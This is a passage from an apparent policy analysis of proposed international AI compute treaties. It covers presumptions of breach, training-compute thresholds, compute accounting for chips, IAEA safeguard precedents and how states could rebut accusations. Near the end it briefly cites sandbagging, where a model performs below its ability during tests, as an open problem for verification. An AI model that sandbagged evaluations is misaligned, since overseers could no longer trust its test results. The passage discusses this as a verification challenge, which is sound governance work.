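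For other states, the position is reversed. The weather agency's state has no vote unless it joins the council, and the two members could find against it whenever they agreed. It could not appeal, because Article XI does not provide for a court, although the notes mention that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take suitable cases to the ICJ. If one of the two powers were its ally, the state would probably escape a finding even if it were guilty.

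Inspectors can also veto a run before training begins. A run above 10^22 FLOP is legal only if both the US and the Chinese inspectors approve it. They check that the run uses permitted techniques, but the draft sets no other test for refusal. The assumption of aim rests partly on a lack of authorisation, which a rival government could therefore help to create by refusing approval.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies. A treaty that either country refused to join would achieve little, and two members can change the rules faster than a large assembly can. These are good reasons to expect vetoes in any real agreement, which suggests that a presumption would bind weaker states much more tightly than the two with the most chips.

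### Broken chips, idle chips and licences

Other defaults in the draft have milder consequences. Article V(7) treats broken, surplus and discarded AI chips as working until the agency has coordinated certification of their destruction. If a laboratory owns 20 H100s and five have burned out, it still has 20 under the agreement and must declare the cluster, even if an engineer reports that the five no longer work. As with the Soviet tanker aircraft under SALT II, a state can change the count only by changing the hardware, in this case by destroying it under supervision.

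A rule that ignores contrary evidence is defensible here. Someone could repair a supposedly dead chip or take parts from it, and any honest owner can escape the rule by having the chip destroyed and its destruction certified. If the rule is wrong about a chip, the owner faces extra paperwork and monitoring but is not accused of anything.

Article VII(3) is the draft's clearest reversal of the burden of proof for chip use. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and other tools are supposed to confirm that declared chips are not doing prohibited work. If the technical agency decides that these methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off under supervision. The agency does not have to suspect a breach, and the rule applies even if the doubt comes from a weakness in its own equipment.

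The article does not presume that the owner has cheated, so a shutdown is not a finding of guilt. The practical burden still falls on the owner, who loses the use of the chips until the agency is satisfied. The agency can lighten this burden by restricting how the chips work. Large-scale training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so chips with slow connections can answer users' requests but are poorly suited to training. An owner who accepts slow connections no longer has to account for every job.

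Article VII(5) allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. This could leave the agency with less assurance, in which case Article VII(3) would require a shutdown. Only the United States and China could veto the agency's assessments of their own sites.

The draft uses the word "presumption" only for permissions. Article VI(4) gives sales of AI chips between member states a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment between members have no presumption either way and need the council's consensus. The drafters chose the default according to how much damage a mistaken approval would do. They explain that chips wear out within a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it had left the agreement.

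Article IV(4) lets the agency create exemptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exemption can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. The weather agency's best protection would be such an exemption, obtained before training and subject to both vetoes. These exemptions are licensing policies like those already described, and the draft does not explain what would overcome them.

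### Earlier treaty texts

An earlier version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is on the book's website. It makes the same assumption about unauthorised development and also provides no way to rebut it, but its institutions are very different. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority without vetoes. With all members present, eight votes could produce a finding against the United States or China.

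Under that version, a training run also counts as approved if the international agency stays silent for 30 days. The later draft requires written approval, so a developer who hears nothing has no authorisation. The book's version gives an accused state a better chance of a hearing that neither rival controls, but it gives the great powers less reason to sign. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law, which may be why neither version deals with rebuttal.

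*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) contains no presumption about anyone's aims. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including their possession and use. A separate clause bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous AI, regardless of the amount of computation. The treaty doesn't link the two bans, so a state that accused another of pursuing superintelligence with a system below the cap would have to prove it without the help of a presumption.

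The treaty of Miotti and Wasil requires states to ensure that anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP "must show" that they are following appropriate safeguards, such as audits, risk assessments and security measures. This burden on developers is a continuing duty to their own government. It applies without any accusation, and a developer's failure to meet it does not count as proof of a state's breach. A rival state that doubted compliance could only consult and negotiate, or use another peaceful method that both sides accepted. A presumption would have little effect in such a treaty, because neither side could make the other appear before a body with power to apply it.

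The 2023 treaty and both versions of the MIRI draft contain no express rebuttable presumption of breach. Adding "unless the Party responsible shows otherwise" to Article II(2)(a) would create one, but only about the run's aim. The run would still violate Article IV. The drafters would also have to choose a standard of proof and someone other than the accuser to apply it.

### Oversight, warnings and automatic inspections

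Other proposals use compute to decide when to allow closer outside scrutiny. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require rigorous oversight of models above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. Exceeding the threshold would trigger this oversight, but the network could pause development only if it judged the risks unacceptable.

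The thresholds in the other proposals they review differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25, while two other proposals suggest 10^23 and 10^24. The weather agency's run would exceed all of these thresholds except PauseAI's. The review also finds that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds than governments have, and lower thresholds cover more harmless models.

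Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about who should have to prove what. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify stopping development. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Current tests are poorly suited to proving either danger or safety. According to Righetti, a model that cannot perform a dangerous task when tested is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. If a treaty required developers to prove that their models are safe in general, many harmless models would fail because there is no method for proving it.

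*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China in which the legality of a training run depends on neither its safety nor its aim. The agreement bans training above a threshold unless the state has declared the run in advance and allows monitoring. Its purpose is to warn each side about what the other is building, and both may continue to build. A state could train a weather model of any size if it declared the run, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be illegal, as under any prior-approval rule.

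Under Daley's scheme, a jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, a form of inspection that limits what the inspectors can see. The parties agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and which penalties follow. These penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, increase in stages. In practice, an accused state therefore gets a chance to explain itself before any drastic response. Daley does not say which side would lose if the inspection were inconclusive. He argues that no technical protocol can decide who should judge ambiguous evidence or how much uncertainty a government should accept.

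He illustrates the problem with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither figure came from the science. The talks produced only a partial ban, which left out underground tests.

A presumption would have settled which side lost a dispute when the seismic record was unclear, but it would not have made inspections less intrusive. According to Daley, governments limit access because they fear espionage, which leaves their rivals uncertain, so the rivals demand more access and the fear grows. A presumption would make this worse, because an accused state would have to reveal more to clear itself.

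Daley's example depends on both countries seeing an advantage in warning each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

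The proposal that deals most directly with the veto problem is in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 paper from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, and found that states rarely demand formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They propose a global network to monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in the compute data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would need to make an accusation.

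The database also supports Andersson Sundén and colleagues' preference for an independent inspectorate. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The MIRI draft would eventually cover most of the world but would still leave decisions to two rivals.

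An automatic trigger creates only a presumption that a facility should be inspected. If inspectors find a weather model, the state has lost some privacy and a few days' work. A weak signal is therefore much easier to justify as grounds for an inspection than for a finding of breach. False alarms could still use up the inspectors' time. If the network checked 500 facilities every week and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand, it would trigger about 26 needless inspections a year. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one state's territory, so false alarms alone could exceed the limit in a country with most of those facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers for later work.

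Automatic inspections would get around a veto on gathering evidence, but somebody would still have to decide what the evidence proved. If that decision required the accused state's consent, the state could stop the treaty body from ruling against it even after inspectors found a banned training run.

### Triggers and consequences compared

The table compares the clauses that set a default or assign a burden, and shows how a state or developer could avoid the consequence of each.

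| Proposal | Trigger | Presumed fact | Rebuttal route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article II(2)(a) | Unauthorised AI development that violates the Article IV limits | The aim is superintelligence | None stated; the state can dispute the figure or show a permit | Exposure to sanctions, sabotage or force under Article XII |
| Scher and colleagues, Article V(7) | A discarded chip without certified destruction | The chip works | Supervised destruction only | The chip still counts |
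| Scher and colleagues, Article VII(3) | Too little assurance about what chips are doing | None; doubt counts against the owner | Verification that satisfies the agency | Chips switched off |
| Scher and colleagues, Articles IV(4) and VI(4) | An exempt type of training run, or a chip sale | None; the default is approval, or denial for sales to outsiders | Reasons for an exception, with no stated test | Permission or refusal |
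| If Anyone Builds It | As in Article II(2)(a) | The aim is superintelligence | None stated | Similar, but a council majority can find a breach |
| Miotti and Wasil, above 10^24 FLOP | The compute figure | None; flat ban | None based on purpose | States must prohibit the system |
| Miotti and Wasil, 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | The compute figure | None | Developer shows that it follows safeguards | National regulation |
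| Scholefield and colleagues | A model above the threshold | None | Audits | Oversight, and a pause if the risks are unacceptable |
| Daley | Evidence of an undeclared run above the threshold | None about purpose | Records and managed access | Penalties that increase in stages |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An anomaly in compute data | The site deserves inspection | The inspection itself | A challenge inspection, with no finding of breach |

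## The two triggers: a compute figure and undeclared chip use

To trigger a presumption, an accuser would still have to prove either that a training run exceeded a certain amount of computation or that somebody used monitored chips without declaring the purpose. Scher and colleagues set thresholds for both but leave many measurement details to annexes not yet written.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

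One calculation starts from the model:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

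Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2025 study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared this with a fuller calculation that accounted for the length of the training texts. That calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's estimate was only about 6 per cent too low.

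The formula needs adjusting for some designs. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only those. The formula also leaves out the computation a system uses to generate its own training data, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

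Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent when developers train language models, because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or earlier steps finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The JRC study recommends the hardware calculation to regulators because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model. An accuser would usually have to use it, because developers may treat N and D as trade secrets, whereas satellite images and power readings can suggest how many chips a site has and how long they ran. The accuser would still have to guess the utilisation and the number format.

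### When a guess crosses the line

A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. FP16 stores each number in 16 binary digits and FP8 in eight, and an H100 works about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. At half utilisation, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep undeclared perform a combined 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in 14.6 days, and the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in four years. Using FP8 halves these times to 7.3 days and two years. The draft's estimate of about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP fits FP8, but it fits FP16 only if the chips run at their full peak, which they never do in practice.

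A given model needs about the same number of operations in either format, and the draft counts an FP8 operation as a full FLOP, so the developer's own count hardly depends on the format. But an outsider who knows only the number of chips and days gets an estimate twice as high by assuming FP8.

Suppose an accuser establishes that a foreign data centre ran 1,000 H100s on a single training run for 30 days. The table shows how much computation the run could have used.

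| Assumed utilisation | FP16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.51 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40 per cent | 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 per cent | 1.54 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.08 × 10^24 FLOP |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and all six assumptions are realistic. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the run was legal under one assumption, barely illegal under two and clearly illegal under three, so an accuser who could pick the assumption could determine whether the run was judged legal.

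This uncertainty matters only for runs near the threshold, so it would help the weather agency from the earlier example little. The agency's 1,000 chips ran for 87 days, and even at 20 per cent utilisation in FP16 they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### A margin for error

The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* stresses that both calculations are approximations and suggests that regulators allow a margin of error. In a treaty, the size of that margin would determine which mistakes the presumption caused.

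Suppose a treaty limits runs to 10^24 FLOP, and outside estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the presumption arises at an estimate of 10^24, a legal run of half that size can trigger it. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^24 protects every legal run, but an illegal run of 3.9 × 10^24 could be estimated at 1.95 × 10^24 and go unnoticed. Only runs above four times the limit are certain to trigger the presumption. In general, if estimates can be off by a factor of m, a threshold of m times the limit protects every legal run but may miss illegal runs of up to m² times the limit.

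Setting the trigger above the treaty's compute limit would be reasonable for a presumption of breach, because a state just over the limit gains little and a false accusation can do great harm. It would make less sense for a request for information, which burdens an innocent state very little. A treaty could use the limit itself to trigger requests for information and the higher figure to trigger the presumption.

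A state's own declaration needs no such margin, since the state has the logs, but the reporting rules can inflate the figure. When chips handle several number formats at once, the JRC study recommends calculating with the peak speed of the smallest format, and accepts that this may overstate the total. The overstatement is harmless when the figure only determines which developers should notify a regulator. But if the same declaration could trigger a presumption of breach, an honest state that followed the guidance might report twice the compute it used and be presumed in breach as a result.

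### Checking a declared figure

The JRC study proposes that regulators check a declared figure by asking for both calculations and comparing them, perhaps with a third estimate based on the electricity the run consumed. Earlier research found that the two calculations differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. The JRC study proposes treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

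An estimate between two and ten times the declared figure looks odd but proves little. Suppose a state declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP and its electricity bills imply 3 × 10^24, or 3.3 times as much. That gap would not show non-compliance under the study's test, even though the declared figure is below the MIRI draft's limit and the estimate is above it.

The study acknowledges that comparison also cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies the information for both calculations. Checking the run directly would require access to the hardware.

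Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record which chips a customer used and for how long, partly for billing. These records show the most computation the customer could have done on the rented chips, but not how much of it went into one model. The records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would depend on foreign cooperation. A treaty could make that cooperation compulsory, which is one advantage over a regional law.

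A regulator could also estimate how much computation went into training a finished model from its test scores, since models trained with more computation usually perform better. The study suggests this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. But a developer could get a surprisingly good score either by using more computation than it declared or by finding a more efficient method.

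### Better algorithms and a fixed line

Such methods also change what one can infer about a model from a compute figure. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in required computation. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train in the first year of a treaty would take about 3.7 × 10^22 three years later. After a little more than four years it would take less than 10^22, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft would restrict AI research partly to slow this trend, so its thresholds might last longer than the historical rate implies.

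Whether a fixed compute threshold becomes more or less accurate over time depends on what the treaty presumes about models above it. If it presumes that a model has dangerous abilities, the presumption becomes more accurate for general-purpose models, because a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. But a growing number of dangerous models also fall below the threshold and are not covered. If the treaty instead presumes that a model is among the most advanced in the world, the presumption becomes less accurate, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and a run that was exceptional when the treaty was signed would soon be ordinary.

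This explains why experts disagree about whether to raise or lower thresholds over time. The JRC study proposes a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the threshold would have to rise as the largest runs grow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, want to prevent dangerous capabilities wherever they appear, so they expect to lower the threshold. Drafters can choose between these approaches only once they have decided what they are presuming.

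Neither trend makes the figure a better guide to the weather agency's model. More efficient algorithms do not enable a forecasting model to write code. The cost of a given amount of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a run that costs a million dollars now would cost about $400,000 in three years. More universities and public agencies could then afford to cross a fixed threshold for harmless reasons. The figure is still weak evidence of what somebody made with the computation, even though it is good evidence of how much they used.

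Changing theThresholds also creates a timing problem. The MIRI draft allows the head of its technical agency to change them immediately in urgent cases, for up to 30 days before the council must approve. An 87-day training run could therefore begin legally and finish above a new limit. The draft does not specify which limit would apply, and a presumption would be unfair unless it used the one in force when the run started.

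### Compute accounting

The alternative trigger requires no figure for any particular run. The accuser would point instead to chips whose use nobody had explained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three things that inspectors would have to check: that declared work is what the operator says it is, that it accounts for all the use of known data centres, and that no large data centres are missing from the declarations. The last two checks can fail in very different ways, and a treaty that referred only to "undeclared use" would not distinguish between them.

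*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting for known data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

A declared site with 1,000 H100s has 2.16 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its verified records cover 1.95 million, 210,000 are unaccounted for, or about a tenth of the total. To check whether these could hide a banned run, inspectors should assume the fastest plausible training, at 60 per cent utilisation in FP8. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then need about 234,000 chip-hours. This is more than the gap, so the operator has shown that no banned run took place without having to explain the missing hours.

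The same site could not show that it had stayed below 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size needs only about 2,300 chip-hours, which 1,000 chips provide in less than two and a half hours.

Compute accounting is also harder at large sites. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the 234,000 needed for a banned run are only about 0.1 per cent of them. Hardly any business records are complete enough to rule out a gap that small. Compute accounting can therefore clear a medium-sized site of breaking the MIRI draft's main limit, but it would leave an unexplained gap at almost every very large site, including those that had complied.

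The tools for verifying the entries are also immature. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions for monitored sites as unfinished. Until the tools improve, some gaps will appear because the inspectors' equipment is limited.

### Innocent gaps

Most causes of a gap are ordinary. Chips sit idle while operators wait for customers, networking cable or the next job. Engineers also take servers offline for repairs and test them afterwards.

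According to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*, something fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. When Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed roughly every three hours, which cut utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent. So a state could not credibly blame faults for losing a third of its capacity. But a 1 per cent loss at the site with 100,000 chips would be 2.16 million chip-hours, nine times what a banned run needs.

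The MIRI draft may create gaps of its own because it counts broken chips as working. If five of a laboratory's 20 H100s had burned out, a quarter of its capacity would appear to be missing when inspectors compared its work with the register.

Other gaps come from real work that the operator cannot or will not describe. A data centre may run military simulations or analyse medical records under strict privacy rules. Some AI companies promise not to store certain customers' data, so no record of the prompts exists. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small customers vouch for their own use and keeping other data for only a few days, though they expect this to make the accounts less precise.

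Inspectors could check a declared job by repeating part of it and comparing the results, but these may differ even if the record is complete and honest. Chips round numbers slightly, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them, so two honest runs of the same program may give different outputs. Engineers can fix the order in advance, though this slows the program somewhat. A treaty that penalised mismatches without requiring a fixed order would penalise differences caused only by rounding.

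Power readings could help distinguish some of these cases. Idle, broken and disconnected chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so a gap in the records with low power use is easy to explain. It is more suspicious if many chips drew full power for weeks and left no record, but lawful secret work would look the same. Only unexplained hours at full power should count towards a presumption, and only once there are enough of them for a prohibited run. Even then, they would show only that the state had an opportunity to break the rule.

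### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with incomplete accounts for half a century. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none of it goes into weapons. The agency bases its agreements with these countries on INFCIRC/153, a model text it published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

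The model divides each country's nuclear sites into areas and requires an account for each:

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last measured stock plus recorded arrivals minus recorded departures. The physical inventory is what people find when they measure the material again. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, its book inventory is 105 kilograms. If its physical inventory is 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

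That kilogram can be interpreted only if the measurement error is known, and paragraph 30 of the model requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. If the measurements could be off by 1.5 kilograms, it is possible that nothing left the plant. If they are accurate to within 0.2 kilograms, error can't account for the whole kilogram, and somebody has to explain where the rest went.

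The model also has separate entries for innocent losses. Operators record material that nuclear reactions turned into other elements, measured waste they discarded, and accidental losses. An inspector subtracts these amounts before comparing the measured stock with the books. A compute treaty could have similar entries for idle time, repairs, failed chips and classified work. It could also require a stated margin of error for every total, without which a gap in the accounts would not be a usable trigger.

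Miscounted plutonium is still in the plant, so the IAEA can order a new inventory, which Baker and colleagues describe as a common response to ambiguous findings. Computation is harder to account for in this respect, because if neither the operator nor a meter recorded the chip-hours at the time, nobody can count them later.

### Undeclared sites

According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), the IAEA must verify that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. For years it was much better at verifying correctness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system as a result.

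An undeclared site is usually stronger evidence against a state than a gap at a declared one. When a state declares a site, it invites inspectors in, and a gap there may come from bad bookkeeping. A state that leaves out an entire large data centre has withheld the information needed to check it, and is unlikely to have overlooked 100,000 chips by mistake.

The MIRI draft's examples of clusters that a state must declare include three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, or 24 chips in total. There are many ways a state could miss so few chips. For example, three university departments in one building could each buy such a server without knowing about the others, and together they would have created an undeclared site.

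Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, says that when a state fails to declare nuclear material or activities, inspectors start by presuming that the failure may be part of a plan to divert material to weapons. The state then has to satisfy the IAEA that it was not. Carlson lists possible innocent reasons, such as misunderstandings, poor training and weak national regulators, and says that all of these were present in South Korea and Egypt. In the mid-2000s, the IAEA's Board of Governors considered both countries' breaches very serious but found neither country in non-compliance.

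The strength of Carlson's presumption depends on what the state failed to declare. An undeclared uranium enrichment plant makes diversion the most likely explanation, but a small quantity of undeclared material may not. A compute treaty could use a similar scale. An inspection and a corrected register would be enough for an undeclared cluster of 24 chips. A presumption of prohibited training would be much easier to defend if the undeclared cluster had thousands of chips and the fast connections that large training runs need.

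Someone would first have to find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Steady, heavy electricity use is one sign of a data centre, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines use power the same way. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Power data can justify inspecting a building, but a presumption should apply only after inspectors have found chips inside.

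### Chips without a known location or owner

A treaty could also start from the world's total stock of chips and treat any that nobody could trace as suspect. Koopmanschap and Barten provide the best figures for judging this idea, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced about 15 per cent to facilities it had identified and 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them.

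These percentages measure different things. The 15 per cent comes from a search that covered only large facilities visible in public sources, so it does not mean the other 85 per cent were hidden. Most of those chips belonged to known companies, but nobody had published which buildings they were in. A rule that treated every unlocated chip as suspect would cover about 17 million chips, including millions owned by well-known cloud companies.

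A rule based on ownership would cover 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of them to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

A million chips is still a lot. If each were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 per cent utilisation in FP16, together they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes, so it is reasonable for governments to want to find them.

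The number of missing chips has a basic defect as a trigger, because a presumption has to apply to a particular state and a chip with no known owner or location can't be tied to one. Attributing the missing chips to countries in proportion to their known purchases would only be another guess. The figures also depend on what companies publish, so a country whose companies disclose little would look worse than one whose companies issue detailed annual reports, even if both obeyed the treaty.

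If each state had to submit a register of its chips with serial numbers, inspectors could compare it with factory and export records. If those records showed that 5,000 chips had arrived in a country whose register listed 4,000, inspectors could identify the unlisted chips and would have grounds to ask that country's government for an explanation. The 1,000 unlisted chips might have burned out, moved abroad or never left a warehouse, so the discrepancy would still be weak evidence that anyone had used them for training.

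### Unable to verify

Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement lets the Board do more than demand an explanation. If the Board concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, it may report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly and take other measures that the agency's statute allows. On this wording, the Board does not have to find that diversion took place.

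Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without definitive proof, because they doubted that inspectors would ever obtain it. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, for example. But Carlson does not think the Board can infer diversion merely from not knowing what happened to some material. Carlson would require evidence that diversion is more likely than not, and a serious investigation of any reasonable explanation the state offers.

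This standard is more demanding than the text of paragraph 19, which does not mention probabilities. A Board that followed the paragraph literally could act on doubt alone. Carlson also accepts that a state's refusal to cooperate is enough for a finding of non-compliance if it prevents the agency from verifying anything. The case of a state that cooperates fully but whose accounts still do not add up remains unclear. Under a compute treaty, this would often happen with very large data centres.

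The paragraph gives the accused state some protection. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. But the state has little recourse if it disagrees with the Board's finding, because paragraph 22 lets states take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration but excludes findings under paragraph 19.

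The Board has combined this ground with others. In 1993 it reported North Korea both for non-compliance and for the agency's inability to verify that no diversion had occurred, according to the title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In June 2025 it made both findings about Iran, after years of requests for information about undeclared material at several sites. The inability to verify followed long disputes over cooperation and did not rest on a single gap in the accounting records.

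Copying paragraph 19 into a compute treaty now would be risky, because the tools for verifying chip use are much less developed than those for weighing plutonium. A treaty body would often be unable to verify that no prohibited training had taken place, even if the state had complied. The MIRI draft's shutdown rule is a milder response to the same kind of doubt, because it involves no finding against the chips' owner.

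## What a state would have to show in rebuttal

An accused state could argue that the compute figure is wrong, that the chips were not training a model, that the treaty authorised or exempted the run, or that the run was harmless despite its size.

Who has to prove these points depends partly on the trigger. If the trigger is a training run above a set amount of compute, the accuser must prove both that the chips were used for training and that the run exceeded that amount, so the state only has to leave the tribunal in doubt about one of them. If the trigger is unexplained chip use, the accuser only has to prove the unexplained hours, and the state must then show that the chips were not training a prohibited model.

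### Evidence for the four answers

A state that disputes the figure needs records of how many chips ran, for how long and in which number format. It can prove some of this today. Suppose an accuser assumes that a data centre ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days, but inspectors count 300 and purchase records show that the site never had more. Even the fastest plausible training on 300 chips would have used about 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a limit of 10^24. If the run used no chips elsewhere, the state can rebut the accusation without revealing anything about its model. It would be harder to prove that 1,000 chips worked at 20 per cent of peak speed rather than 60, because the evidence would be logs kept by the state's own engineers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

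To show that the chips were not training a model, a state would need the code they ran and the results. Anyone can check the output of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near certainty. For other work, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors classify the program from its code or data traffic, or that the state disclose the work if it is not sensitive. A weather agency that ran an ordinary physical simulation could hand over the program today, but a defence ministry that simulated missile flights would have to rely on power and traffic readings, which do not always distinguish training from other work.

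Authorisation is the easiest rebuttal to prove, because the treaty body should have its own copy of the permit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that would be the written approval of the US and Chinese inspectors. A dispute could still arise over whether the run was the one they approved. A developer can prepare for this by giving the treaty body a hash of its code and data before training starts. The hash is a short string calculated from the files. Changing the files changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the files from it. If the developer later has to reveal the code, inspectors can recompute the hash and confirm that the code is the same.

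How hard it is to prove that a run was harmless depends on the model and on what the treaty means by harm. The weather agency's model takes in temperatures, pressures and winds and outputs the same kinds of data. Inspectors who had the finished model could confirm with existing tools that it does not write or program. A large language model is much harder to clear, because tests can miss some of its abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test, among the open problems.

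A state would also have to prove that the model inspectors tested came from the training run in dispute. Otherwise, it could train a banned model and show inspectors a harmless one, and even a perfect test would not reveal the swap.

### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors could establish that link by repeating part of the training, a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, records the data it used between saves, and gives hashes of these records to the treaty body. After an accusation, inspectors pick some intervals at random. They load the saved model from the start of each one, train it on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved model.

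This could be much faster than repeating the whole run. The weather agency's run lasted 87 days, or 2,088 hours. To hide the training of a general-purpose model that used 10^24 FLOP inside a record of 3 × 10^24, the agency would have to falsify about a third of those hours. If a fraction f of the record is false and inspectors check k random hours, the chance that they pick at least one false hour is

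1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is one third and k is eight, the chance is 96 per cent. Repeating eight hours of work on another 1,000 H100s would take eight hours, plus setup time.

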